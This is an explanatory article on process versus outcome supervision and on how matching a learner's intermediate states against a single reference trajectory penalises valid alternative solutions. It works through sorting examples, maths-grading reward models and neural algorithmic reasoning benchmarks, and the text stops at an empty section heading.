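# Multiple valid solution paths and supervision against reference states

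## Intermediate states, reference trajectories and why correct paths multiply

An AI system that sorts a list, runs a program or solves an equation produces partial results before the final one. Each partial result is an *intermediate state*, such as a partly sorted list, the values of a program's variables after some line, or a line of algebra. In a neural network, it can also be a hidden vector, the row of numbers that one stage of the network passes to the next. The sequence of states from the problem to the result is a *trajectory*, or path. Anyone who trains or checks such a system can examine only the final result or the intermediate states as well.

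Checking a solution's intermediate states requires a standard for what those states should be. A recorded correct solution, called the *reference trajectory*, is a convenient standard. *Reference matching* checks whether each of the learner's states agrees with the recorded state at the same step, such as the third with the third. However, most problems have more than one correct solution, so a learner's state can differ from the reference and still be correct.

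### Process and outcome supervision

Researchers call feedback on the final result alone *outcome supervision*, and feedback on the steps *process supervision*. An overseer learns from a wrong result only that there was an error somewhere, and a right result can come from faulty steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model's solution relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but a check on the final number passes it because the answer, 12, is right.

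They also measured how often solutions with the right answer contained bad steps. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to reproduce human-written solutions line by line. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, human graders found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The gap is probably real, though the graders disagreed a good deal. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if only mistakes found by both graders count, and rises to 31.7% if a mistake found by either one counts.

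Six months later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried harder mathematics and far more human feedback. They collected 800,000 *step labels*, marks that record whether one step of a written solution is correct. A reward model (a model that scores solutions) learned from these labels and then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each test problem. Its pick was correct 78.2% of the time, well ahead of a reward model that had learned from final answers. Those two models had seen different training data, so the team repeated the comparison at small scale on identical solutions, with a large reward model standing in for the human labellers. Step labels won again. In their set-up a correct solution carries the same information either way, namely that every step is right. The advantage lies in the wrong solutions, where the labels also give the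 location of the first mistake. (Even that takes some care, since the step where an error shows need not be the one where it began, the concern of *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026).)

Overseers also want the steps because some results are too hard to judge whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider one such case, deciding from a large body of AI-generated research whether a new AI system is safe. People might split that question into smaller ones, check those, and combine the verdicts. The paper warns that some of the parts will still call for judgement on which experts disagree. The parts also depend on one another, so ten papers resting on one mistaken assumption can look like ten separate pieces of evidence. Splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how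 far that is true for research of this kind.

Outcome supervision is still widely used. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how automatic answer checks and program tests drive much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding models. Human evaluation, meanwhile, gets more expensive as the written reasoning gets longer. The evidence for scoring single steps still comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have answers that can be checked immediately. Steps in open-ended agent work often have no such answers, a limit that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) stresses. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate form of supervision that labels every *k*-th step. It is nearly full process supervision at *k* = 1 and becomes pure outcome supervision once *k* reaches the length of the chain.

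### Judging a step, or matching it

Process supervision can mean judging a step on its merits, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did, or comparing it with a recorded step. Uesato and colleagues used comparison when they trained a model to imitate the text of human solutions. Only comparison makes a correct step look wrong because it differs from the recorded one.

Neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, uses the comparison in its plainest form. Its standard test set, *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), supplies recorded intermediate states of each algorithm as training targets, under the name of *hints*. Take bubble sort, which runs along a list comparing neighbours and swaps any pair that is out of order. A hint for it holds the current order of the list and the two positions due for comparison, as Rodionov and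 Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, explain. The network then pays for every departure from the record. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, gives the training loss, which in simplified form is

$$\text{loss} = \ell(r_T, s_T) + \sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \ell(r_t, s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reference state at the same step, and $\ell$ measures the distance between them. The first term is outcome supervision. The sum is the reference matching, and without it the network trains only on problems and answers.

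### Sorting 3, 2, 1

The difficulty appears even in a problem as small as sorting the list 3, 2, 1, where the only permitted step is to swap two neighbours. Suppose the recorded solution is in the middle column.

| Step | Reference | Another path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 321 |
| 2 | 231 | 312 |
| 3 | 213 | 132 |
| 4 | 123 | 123 |

Both paths take three swaps, which is the minimum, because three pairs of numbers start in the wrong order (3 before 2, 3 before 1, 2 before 1) and swapping neighbours can correct only one pair at a time. Yet the paths share no state between start and end. The six possible orders of three numbers form a ring in which each swap moves one place round, and 321 sits directly opposite 123. The reference path follows one side of the ring, and the other path follows the opposite side.

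Let $x$ be the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ a path, where $s_1$ is the starting point and $s_T$ the result. A *valid path* is any path that reaches a correct result by permitted steps, whether or not anybody has recorded it, and $V(x)$ is the set of all valid paths. The reference $r_1, \dots, r_T$ is one member of $V(x)$. For 3, 2, 1, $V(x)$ contains both columns of the table and longer paths around the ring.

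A *false penalty* is a lower score, or a training loss, that a valid path receives because it differs from the reference. A learner that goes through 312 and 132 receives one at each state, though neither is a mistake. The effect also appears in benchmarks that don't involve sorting. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which evaluates models' step-by-step work on science problems with images, scored the same work against several correct solutions and got substantially different results.

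The *acceptable set*, $A(x)$, contains the states or paths that a supervisor has marked as correct. With one reference, it has one member. Ideally $A(x)$ would equal $V(x)$, but $V(x)$ usually grows too quickly with problem size to list in full, and anything in $V(x)$ but not in $A(x)$ can be wrongly penalized.

An *invariant* is a property that every state or step of every valid path must have, and that someone can check without a reference. In the sorting problem, every state must contain 1, 2 and 3 exactly once, and every step must swap two neighbours. The states 312 and 132 pass, just as 231 and 213 do, while 331 fails. A learner can satisfy both conditions without making progress, for example by swapping the 3 and the 2 back and forth forever.

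### Where the extra paths come from

Valid paths multiply for several reasons, and all of them show up in sorting:

- Ties. In 3, 2, 1 both neighbouring pairs are out of order, and either may go first.
- Independent steps in another order. In 2, 1, 4, 3 the front pair and the back pair each need one swap, and neither swap affects the other.
- A different method. Selection sort finds the smallest number and exchanges it with the one in front, which takes 321 to 123 in a single move.
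- Coarser or finer steps. Someone who writes the list down after each full pass of bubble sort, and not after each swap, records 321, 213, 123.
- Equivalent notation. The sorted list can appear as 123, or as a set of pointers from each number to the one before it.
- Harmless detours. The path 321, 231, 321, 312, 132, 123 swaps the 3 and the 2, swaps them back, and then gets on with the job.

The single move of selection sort is valid only if the rules permit swaps between non-adjacent numbers. $V(x)$ therefore depends on the permitted steps as well as on the problem, and a supervisor can't determine which paths are correct without first deciding what counts as a step.

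Ties are the easiest source to overlook, because ordinary software breaks them by a fixed rule and shows only one result. Depth-first search explores a network of points by following one route as far as it goes before backing up. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) show a small network with two valid visiting orders, of which the standard benchmark data would contain only the one picked by the program's tie-breaking rule. In their own experiments, they counted a solution as valid if the algorithm could produce it with random tie-breaking. Differences in order also matter in longer tasks. *Search-P1* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions by running searches, gives credit for completing the steps of a reference plan in any order.

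Written mathematics combines several of these sources in a few lines. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. In the sample solution, *x* is the numerator, and the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 becomes 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), then 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* = 14. A student could leave out the middle equation or write 0.4 for 2/5. Another student might write the fraction as 2*k*/(5*k*), solve 5*k* = 6*k* − 7 to get *k* = 7, and find that the numerator is 14 without writing any line from the sample solution.

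Detours are the only source on the list for which people disagree about whether the path deserves full marks. Uesato and colleagues told graders to count a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution. Under that rule, moving from 231 back to 321 is a mistake, because the 2 and the 3 must swap again later. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral if it was a poor suggestion but technically valid. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) is deliberately stricter. It uses a language model to sort the steps of solutions that reach the right answer into useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error, and it penalizes the learner for every category except "useful". A designer may well want this penalty for waste. It differs from a false penalty, which a path receives for being unlike the record even when it is just as short.

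### When there is only one path

Sometimes the reference is the only right answer. A fixed program on a fixed input goes through one sequence of states if it draws no random numbers and does not depend on the timing of parallel processes. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model for code whose training data include the local variables of Python programs after each executed line. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, gives a small example in which a function adds 1 to its input and the main program calls it with 3. The recorded states are *x* = 3, then *y* = 4, then *z* = 4 back in the main program. A prediction of *y* = 5 is wrong, and comparing it with the record correctly marks it as an error.

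A reference trajectory still needs a fixed level of detail, because accurate records of the same program run can contain different states. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, train language models to imitate a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. At a function call, the user can step into the function and see every line of it, or step over it and see only what comes next in the main program. Rahmani gets a similar effect by editing the program to break a nested expression into several temporary assignments, which adds states to the trace but leaves the result unchanged.

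A program's trace is also unique only in the forward direction. Sorting 3, 2, 1 gives one trace, but the sorted list 1, 2, 3 could have come from any of six starting orders. Beck and colleagues use sorting to illustrate why predicting a program's earlier states from its later ones has many right answers.

Whether multiple correct paths exist depends on what the learner has to do. "Run this bubble sort on 3, 2, 1" has one correct trace, but "Sort 3, 2, 1" has many, even though the same recorded states could serve as training targets for both. Numeroso points out that without the hints all sorting algorithms are indistinguishable to the network, so a researcher who wants it to learn insertion sort in particular has good reason to penalise anything else. If the researcher only wants sorted lists, the same loss term penalises correct solutions that take a different path.

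## How matching a reference penalises correct work

A supervisor who matches work against a reference has to decide where to divide the work into states, which reference state to compare with each one, how to score the agreement, and how to use the score. Any of these decisions can make a valid path lose marks.

### From states to penalties

Sorting divides naturally into steps because every swap gives a new list, but written reasoning has no such natural divisions, and researchers split it in different ways. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, train a small language model on a stronger model's solutions, which they split at the numbered headings. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, split reasoning into pieces of equal length. Software for testing agents (language models that act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database) often keeps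 only the tool calls.

Suppose the supervisor compares the learner's state with the reference state at the same step and counts the cells that agree. In the sorting example, the learner's 312 is compared with the reference's 231, and then its 132 with 213. No cells agree in either comparison, so a correct solution scores zero out of six on its intermediate states. Now suppose a faulty learner writes 331 at step 2, permanently losing the 2. Two of its three cells agree with 231, so the corrupt list scores higher than the correct one.

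Partial credit for near misses doesn't repair this. Deng and colleagues reward a step by its textual similarity to the expert's step, 2*M*/*T*, where *T* is the combined length of the two texts and *M* is the length of the blocks they share. The strings 312 and 231 share the block "31", which gives 2 × 2/6, or 0.67. But 331 shares the same block with 231 and also gets 0.67. The valid state has only drawn level with the corrupt one. (The method's real inputs are lines of mathematics and shell commands, where similar text is better evidence of similar content than it is for three digits.)

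The score then becomes a label, a reward or a loss. A threshold is enough for a label. *BacktrackAgent*, a 2025 system for operating phone screens, counts typed text as correct if its overlap with the recorded text exceeds 0.8. For a reward, *DriveMLP* (2026) compares a simulated car's position with an expert driver's position at the same time step:

$$r_t = \exp\left(-\alpha \,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t + \epsilon}\right).$$

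Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the two cars, $\kappa_t$ is how far the expert moved in that time step, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the reward falls, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A car that drives the same road a few seconds behind the expert loses reward throughout the drive. The designers end the episode when the car strays too far, because the reward is meaningful only near the expert's path.

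*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate on-screen interfaces, shows the effect on a learner using one state and three actions: the demonstrated action, another that also works, and a mistake. Matching credits only the demonstrated action. A learner that picks the demonstrated action half the time and the working alternative the other half is never wrong, but its matching score is 0.5. A learner that picks the mistake instead of the alternative is wrong half the time and gets the same score. Training on that score gives the learner no reason to prefer the alternative to the mistake.

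Phone-control data show the same gap between matching and success. In *Android in the Wild* (2023), human judges typically passed more episodes than complete action matching did, because many tasks allow several valid actions. This happened even though the matching rule treated two taps as equal if both landed within the same on-screen element, enlarged to 240% of its size. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) illustrates its metrics with three runs that complete their tasks, but none matches the recorded sequence in both position and text.

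Some evaluators reduce false penalties by putting the learner back on the reference path after every step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) does this in testing, and Deng and colleagues do it in training by supplying the expert's earlier steps. In the sorting example, the learner proposes 312 and gets zero, but then continues from 231, where the only efficient move leads to 213 and full marks, so it receives one false penalty instead of two. However, the learner never finishes its own route, so nobody finds out whether that route works.

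### What each alignment rule forgives

Agent-testing software offers alignment rules as settings. Google's Agent Development Kit has three for tool calls, listed in its *Evaluation Criteria*: exact, in-order and any-order matching. A fourth option is to use a language model to match the agent's steps to the reference. The table compares how the four options handle the sources of extra paths from the previous section.

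| Why the path differs | Same position | Same order, gaps allowed | Any order, extras allowed | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie broken differently | No | No | Sometimes | Can |
| Independent steps reordered | No | No | Yes, if it compares steps | Can |
| Different method | No | No | No | Depends on the prompt |
| Finer steps | No | Yes, if it compares states | Yes, if it compares states | Can |
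| Coarser steps | No | No | No | Can |
| Equivalent notation | No | No | No | Can |
| Harmless detour | No | Yes | Yes | Not always |

In-order matching requires every reference item to appear in sequence but allows others in between. Google Cloud compares this to following a recipe and adding a few extra spices. The path 321, 231, 321, 231, 213, 123 undoes its first swap and then repeats it. Same-position matching finds mismatches from the third state onwards, while in-order matching passes the path because it contains the whole reference in sequence. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, implements both rules. Its optional ban on repeated tools runs before both, so a test that uses the ban fails a harmless retry even with in-order matching.

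Alignment rules for states can take a common form, which *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) writes as

$$r_t = -\min_{s^e \in W(t)} \mathrm{Dist}(s_t, s^e).$$

The window $W(t)$ contains the expert states that can be compared with the learner's state $s_t$ at time $t$, and the reward depends on the nearest of them. A window of one state gives same-position matching. A somewhat wider window allows for differences in pace. If the window is the whole expert trajectory, timing stops mattering, but a learner can stay at 321 forever and get a perfect score, because 321 is in the reference. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this by crediting a step only if it resembles a reference step beyond every one credited so far, so repeating an early step earns nothing.

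Matching steps in any order can handle reordered solutions only if the steps are described suitably. With the list 2, 1, 4, 3, someone who starts at the front passes through 1243 and someone who starts at the back passes through 2134. These intermediate states don't match in any order, but both people make the same two swaps. For 3, 2, 1, whether the steps match depends on how they are recorded. The reference exchanges 3 with 2, then 3 with 1, then 2 with 1, and the other path makes the same exchanges in reverse order. The steps therefore match if the record lists the numbers exchanged. If it lists positions instead, the reference is front, back, front and the other path is back, front, back, which don't match in any order.

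A check that ignores order can also pass incorrect work. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends strict matching when an agent must look up a policy before authorising something, and unordered matching when it is gathering information. Most real tasks probably need some of each. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reference path with a graph of milestones. An agent must reach the milestones that a given milestone depends on first, but can otherwise reach them in any order.

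None of the mechanical rules helps when a solution uses a different method or medium from the reference. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, the science benchmark from the previous section, has an extreme case. Its references mix text steps with image steps, and its scoring aligns text in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could write only text in that test, tied for the most correct text answers at 38.3%. Its overall process score was only 38.1, while a pairing of GPT-5.4 with an image generator scored 71.5 with 33.2% of those answers correct. The benchmark counts missing images as missing reasoning, which is defensible if it is meant to test drawing, but the score is a very poor measure of whether the written derivations were correct.

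*AuditKIT* (2026), another evaluation toolkit, describes its reference scores in its documentation as measures of adherence to the reference's structure, not of success at the task. An agent can do the job and still lose marks if it makes independent calls one at a time where the reference makes them in parallel. It can also score well but fail the task, since a record of calls doesn't show whether the agent used their results.

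### A language model as the judge

A language model can align a solution with the reference and score it in one reading. It can recognise that 0.4 equals 2/5, or that one line combines two steps. How it treats a different method depends on its instructions. The step-grading prompt in *ExpRL* (2026) makes the reference solution the ground truth and accepts a step from another approach only if it explicitly supports the same necessary intermediate claims. In the fraction problem from the previous section, the student who writes the fraction as 2*k*/(5*k*) never claims that 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so that student would lose marks under a strict reading of the prompt. *QED-Nano* (2026), which grades whole proofs, instructs its judge to map a different but valid method onto checkpoints with the same logical role.

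*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that giving its judge a reference solution and marking scheme raised the scores of good proofs by an average of 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Without these aids, the judge gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. Averages can hide low marks for unusual proofs, though, and the paper lists some that got too little credit. One valid proof by coordinates mislabelled a point, and the judge then treated every later relation between angles and lines as unjustified. In other cases, a model abandoned a wrong approach and restarted with a complete, correct proof, but the judge gave it almost no points because of the false start.

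### The share of penalties that are false

How much false penalties matter depends on how often the learner is right. Let $c$ be the fraction of its trajectories that are correct and $m$ the fraction of those that match the reference. Suppose that the comparison flags every wrong trajectory. Out of all trajectories, $cm$ are correct and pass, $c(1-m)$ are correct and get flagged anyway, and $1-c$ are wrong and get flagged. The total flagged is $c(1-m) + (1-c) = 1 - cm$, so the share of penalties that fall on correct work is

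$$\frac{c(1-m)}{1-cm}.$$

With $m = 0.25$, as for four equally popular valid paths, and $c = 0.6$, this is 0.45/0.85, or 53%. At $c = 0.9$, it is 0.675/0.775, or 87%.

| Correct trajectories (*c*) | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 60% | 53% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 87% | 82% | 47% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |

For any $m$ below 1, the share rises as the learner improves, because the learner makes fewer mistakes while correct work that differs from the reference is still flagged. Even if nine in ten correct solutions follow the reference, most flags will eventually be false alarms.

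The formula simplifies real training by holding $m$ fixed. A learner trained to match the reference will drift towards it, which raises $m$ and hides the problem by removing the variety of solutions. The formula also treats each trajectory as either flagged or not, although many methods give partial credit. If the comparison misses some wrong trajectories, the share of flags that are false is even higher.

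At the other end of the table, a learner that almost always fails has little correct work to penalise. This may explain the results of Deng and colleagues, who chose training problems so hard for a 7-billion-parameter model that rewarding right answers gave it little to learn from. On four competition mathematics tests, the model averaged 24.6% before training and 24.5% after training on final answers alone. Rewarding similarity to the expert's steps instead raised the average to 27.6%, and switching to final answers afterwards raised it to 28.3%. Training the model to imitate the expert's full text lowered the average to about 16%. The explanation would also fit the order of the best recipe, which rewarded matching while the model was weak and then stopped.

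### SPARE: matching one step with several

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) uses a language model to label the steps of a solution by comparing them with a reference solution. Earlier matching methods paired each step with a single reference step, but SPARE can match one step to several. For example, a student who goes straight from *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 has merged two lines of the reference, so the model checks the new line against both. If the reference is terser than the student's solution, the model judges a student's line together with neighbouring lines. It can also trace a line back to a sentence in the question. In the paper's hand-labelled sample, about 20% of steps needed a match with more than one step.

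On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, SPARE's labels were right 87.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for an earlier method that matched single steps. Rollouts, which label a step by continuing from it and checking the final answers, scored 85.0% in the paper that introduced them for this purpose and 87.3% in the SPARE paper's own version. The twelve-point gap between SPARE and single-step matching suggests that requiring one-to-one pairs lowers accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The 75.6% and 85.0% come from the earlier paper, while the new figures rest on 30 problems. SPARE's model also writes out its reasoning before each label, which the older method did not. On 56 harder problems from the MATH collection, SPARE and rollouts both scored about 76%, and SPARE used less than half as much text.

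Rizvi and colleagues also report that over 80% of the steps SPARE labelled "incorrect" were actually wrong. So fewer than 20% of its penalties fell on correct steps, which is the quantity in the formula, counted by step. That is a decent result, but the MATH sample had equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. A stronger solver would make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the penalties would fall on correct steps.

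SPARE's prompt for MATH instructs the model to label a step incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" with respect to the reference and the question, and it lists "No Step Match" as an error type. This fits poorly with the paper's description of SPARE as not penalising alternative valid solutions. In practice, the labelling model seems to apply a looser standard than the prompt sets. In the one graded example the paper prints, the model labels a student's step correct as a harmless restatement, even though the step corresponds to nothing in the reference.

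The leniency carries over to reward models trained on SPARE's labels. ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, measures how many correct solutions a model passes and in how many faulty ones it finds the earliest error. These are percentages for the MATH portion:

| Source of the training labels | Base model | Correct solutions passed | First errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
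| SPARE | Llama 3, 8B | 91.6 | 6.1 |
| SPARE | Qwen2.5, 3B | 89.2 | 16.0 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | Mistral, 7B | 82.0 | 18.0 |
| Human step labels | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 90.1 | 48.0 |

A model that approved everything would score 100 in the third column and 0 in the fourth, and the Llama version isn't far from that. It gives few false penalties mainly because it gives few penalties of any kind. The model trained on human labels passes about as many correct solutions and finds at least three times as many errors, so a model can avoid false penalties without being this lenient. It is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the labels, because the base models differ. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math, specialises in mathematics and is more than twice the size of the smaller SPARE model, and it was trained on about six times as many examples.

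### Asking how likely the rest of the reference becomes

Zhong and colleagues use P2S, which measures how much more likely the learner's work so far makes the rest of the reference, rather than comparing one state with another. They train a small language model on reading comprehension and medical questions, where answers are free text and recorded reasoning is scarce. The model generates the references itself. Given a question and its right answer, it produces several chains of reasoning, and P2S keeps the one that makes the right answer most probable.

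The reward for every step but the last is

$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the learner's work up to step $i$, and $s_t$ is the reference from its step $t$ to the end. The masked version of the work gives a baseline. If the rest of the reference has probability 0.02 after the learner's work and 0.005 after the masked work, the reward is log 4, about 1.4. Subtracting the baseline removes credit for endings that would be likely anyway. Taking the maximum over $t$ allows the learner to be ahead of the reference or behind it, so merging or splitting steps needn't lower the reward. Using a different method probably still does, since half a solution by one method does little to make the remaining lines of another more likely. P2S gives later steps more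 weight when it combines the step rewards, so a slow start lowers the total less.

P2S reduces false penalties mainly by limiting when it applies this reward. The model makes four attempts at each question during training. P2S uses the reference to score them only if all four fail, and otherwise scores them by outcome alone. A successful attempt therefore never loses reward for differing from the reference, although a good step in a failed attempt still can.

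On the reading questions, average accuracy was 70.7% with the path reward and 68.4% without it. Adding the path reward to the outcome reward for every attempt, rather than only in failed groups, gave 69.9%. Choosing the reference at random from the candidate chains lowered accuracy to 66.2%, so training with a poor reference was worse than training with none. These differences are only a few points and come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a single random seed, so the order of the closer variants could easily change.

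### Matching calculations and limiting length

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use a much simpler comparison on GSM8K. A step earns 1 if its result matches a calculation in the reference solution and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the proportion of steps that match. The wording of a step no longer affects the reward, but the choice of method still does. Suppose the face-mask problem asked how many masks are used over five days, with three outings a day and two masks per outing. One solution calculates 6 masks a day, then 30 in total. Another calculates 15 outings, then 30 masks. Both are correct, but if one is the reference, the other earns a reward of only 0.5 because only its final result matches.

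The reward also penalises solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference, to discourage padding. This is softer than requiring the same length, but a two-step reference still allows at most three steps, so a careful solver who writes out four small calculations would be penalised. Of the 1,319 test problems, 326 have two-step references.

Even so, the matching reward produced the best accuracy. A model with half a billion parameters reached 63.7% when it trained on step matches alone and 53.8% when it trained on final answers alone. Mixed rewards gave 61.1% when step matching made up nine-tenths of the reward and 49.3% when it made up one-tenth. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once and give no error bars, so the dip below final answers alone may be noise.

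The model trained on step matches reasoned worse than the one trained on final answers. On a sample of 45 questions, its solutions were about 6.5 steps away from the reference length, against 3.6 for the other model, and its reasoning was logically sound in 22% of cases, against 40%. Even the proportion of steps that matched the reference was lower, 64% against 77%, although the training rewarded those matches. The paper's abstract states the opposite, that step matching led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The sample is small, but the length penalty clearly didn't prevent padding, and a model can get more answers right under a matching reward while its steps resemble the reference less.

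## What training on one fixed trajectory costs and gains

Grade-school word problems are poorly suited to measuring the drawbacks of training on a fixed path, because nobody can list all the correct solutions or know how much the language model had already learned. Textbook algorithms make a cleaner test because a program can generate as many reference trajectories as an experiment needs, and researchers can train the same network with and without the recorded states.

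### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* covers 30 algorithms, including four ways of sorting, from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. Its software runs each algorithm on random inputs and saves the input, the output and the hints in between. It represents every problem as a set of linked points. In sorting, each number is a point. A *graph neural network* keeps a hidden vector for each point and updates all the vectors at once, using messages from the linked points. Small decoders turn the vectors into predicted hints and a predicted output, which are both used in the loss given earlier. In training, the software can also replace a predicted hint with the true one before the next step, which *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) calls teacher forcing.

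For insertion sort, the recorded states show the list after each insertion. The algorithm takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order, so 52431 becomes 25431, then 24531, 23451 and 12345. The textbook version finds each place by moving left one position at a time. The benchmark's designers left those moves out because a network that sees all the numbers at once can find the place in one step, so they had already adapted the reference states slightly to the learner.

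Every point has a position number, and when an algorithm could choose any of several points, the software picks the one with the smallest number. In sorting, the random inputs are always distinct, so each list has only one correct output, and any penalty for a valid solution must come from the hints. In depth-first search, the recorded output depends on the tie-breaking rule, so training a network only on outputs would still penalize it for another valid visiting order.

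The designers' main argument for hints is that a small set of inputs and outputs may not identify the algorithm that produced them. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level and has the same output as depth-first search whenever the graph contains no loops. The benchmark therefore trains on inputs of 16 points and tests on 64, where a pattern that holds only for small inputs should fail. In the original experiments, one type of network scored over 90% on nearly all the algorithms reported, at 16 points, but no type averaged more than 51% at 64.

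### Accuracy with and without hints

Mahdavi and colleagues trained three types of network both ways and tested them on the larger inputs. The scores are averages over all 30 algorithms and three runs.

| Network | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms that did better without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected message passing | 51.0% | 60.0% | 22 |
| Pointer graph | 52.3% | 57.0% | 20 |
| Graph attention | 44.7% | 49.5% | 16 |

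The top row is the fairest comparison because the fully connected network keeps the same links with or without hints. It also gained the most from losing them. The pointer graph network uses the hints to decide which points to link, so removing them changes its links as well as its training. The graph attention network works in a similar way. Mahdavi and colleagues trained without hints for the rest of the paper. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a later benchmark with the same structure and more varied graphs, also supplies hints but notes that leaving them out may help.

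A network can score well on the test graphs without having learned the procedure. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network without hints to find a graph's bridges, the links whose removal would cut it in two, and it scored 98%. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs in which the same link was a bridge in one graph and not in the other. The network got both right in seven pairs, or 0.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the advantage of training without hints could therefore come from something other than learning the procedure.

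### One problem, four recorded paths

Results from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allow a more direct measurement because the benchmark's four sorting algorithms have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in their hints and number of steps.

| Recorded path | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| Quicksort | 70.5% | 71.6% |
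| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% |

For the first three algorithms, the hints lowered the score by one or two points, which is well within the variation across five runs. For heapsort, they lowered it by 36 points. Heapsort arranges the numbers in a tree before it sorts them, and its hints also describe the state of that tree. The loss from training on a single path evidently depends a great deal on which path was recorded.

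Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that a sequential trajectory can be a poor fit for a parallel network. Insertion sort places one number per step, whereas a graph network could search for every number's predecessor at the same time. To see whether networks do this, they decoded the predictions after each step and compared them with the final ones. Without hints, nearly all the predictions reached their final values in the first few steps. With hints, the updates kept some of the sequential order, and the predicted hints were only loosely connected to the final output. The network may have learned the hints as a separate task.

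Dropping the hints from the standard design usually also removes a useful feedback loop, in which the network takes its predicted hints as input for the next step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the loop but put no loss on what passes through it, which raised the sorting score to 90.7%.

They reached 98.7% by adding a *regulariser*, an extra term in the loss that steers the network without giving it answers. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers goes through the same moves on 3, 2, 1 as on 90, 50, 10, because only the relative order matters. So they gave the network pairs of lists with the same relative order and trained it to represent them alike at every step. For lists $X$ and $X'$, the term at step $t$ is

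$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i), f_t(X',i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i), f_t(X',j)\big)}.$$

Here $f_t(X,i)$ is the hidden vector for the $i$-th number and $\phi$ measures how similar two vectors are. The term is small when each number's vector resembles its counterpart's more than any other number's. All comparison sorts satisfy it, so it favours no particular sorting algorithm. This makes it similar to the invariants discussed later. The idea doesn't always help, though: it changed the scores by half a point or less when applied to finding the lowest-weight set of edges that connects a graph.

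The earlier record of 95.2%, set by Hint-ReLIC, also came from training with hints. Each step of an algorithm depends on only a few of the numbers in its input. A step of bubble sort, for example, compares two numbers, so changing the others shouldn't affect it, and Hint-ReLIC trains the network to ignore them at that step. Outside sorting, Hint-ReLIC beat Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's models on 10 of the 13 tasks with scores for both. The largest gap was on an algorithm for finding shortest paths between all pairs of points, where Hint-ReLIC scored 72.2% and their models scored 42.2%. Hints can therefore be worth using if the network is also trained to ignore the parts of the input that don't matter at each step.

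### A network that sorts too early

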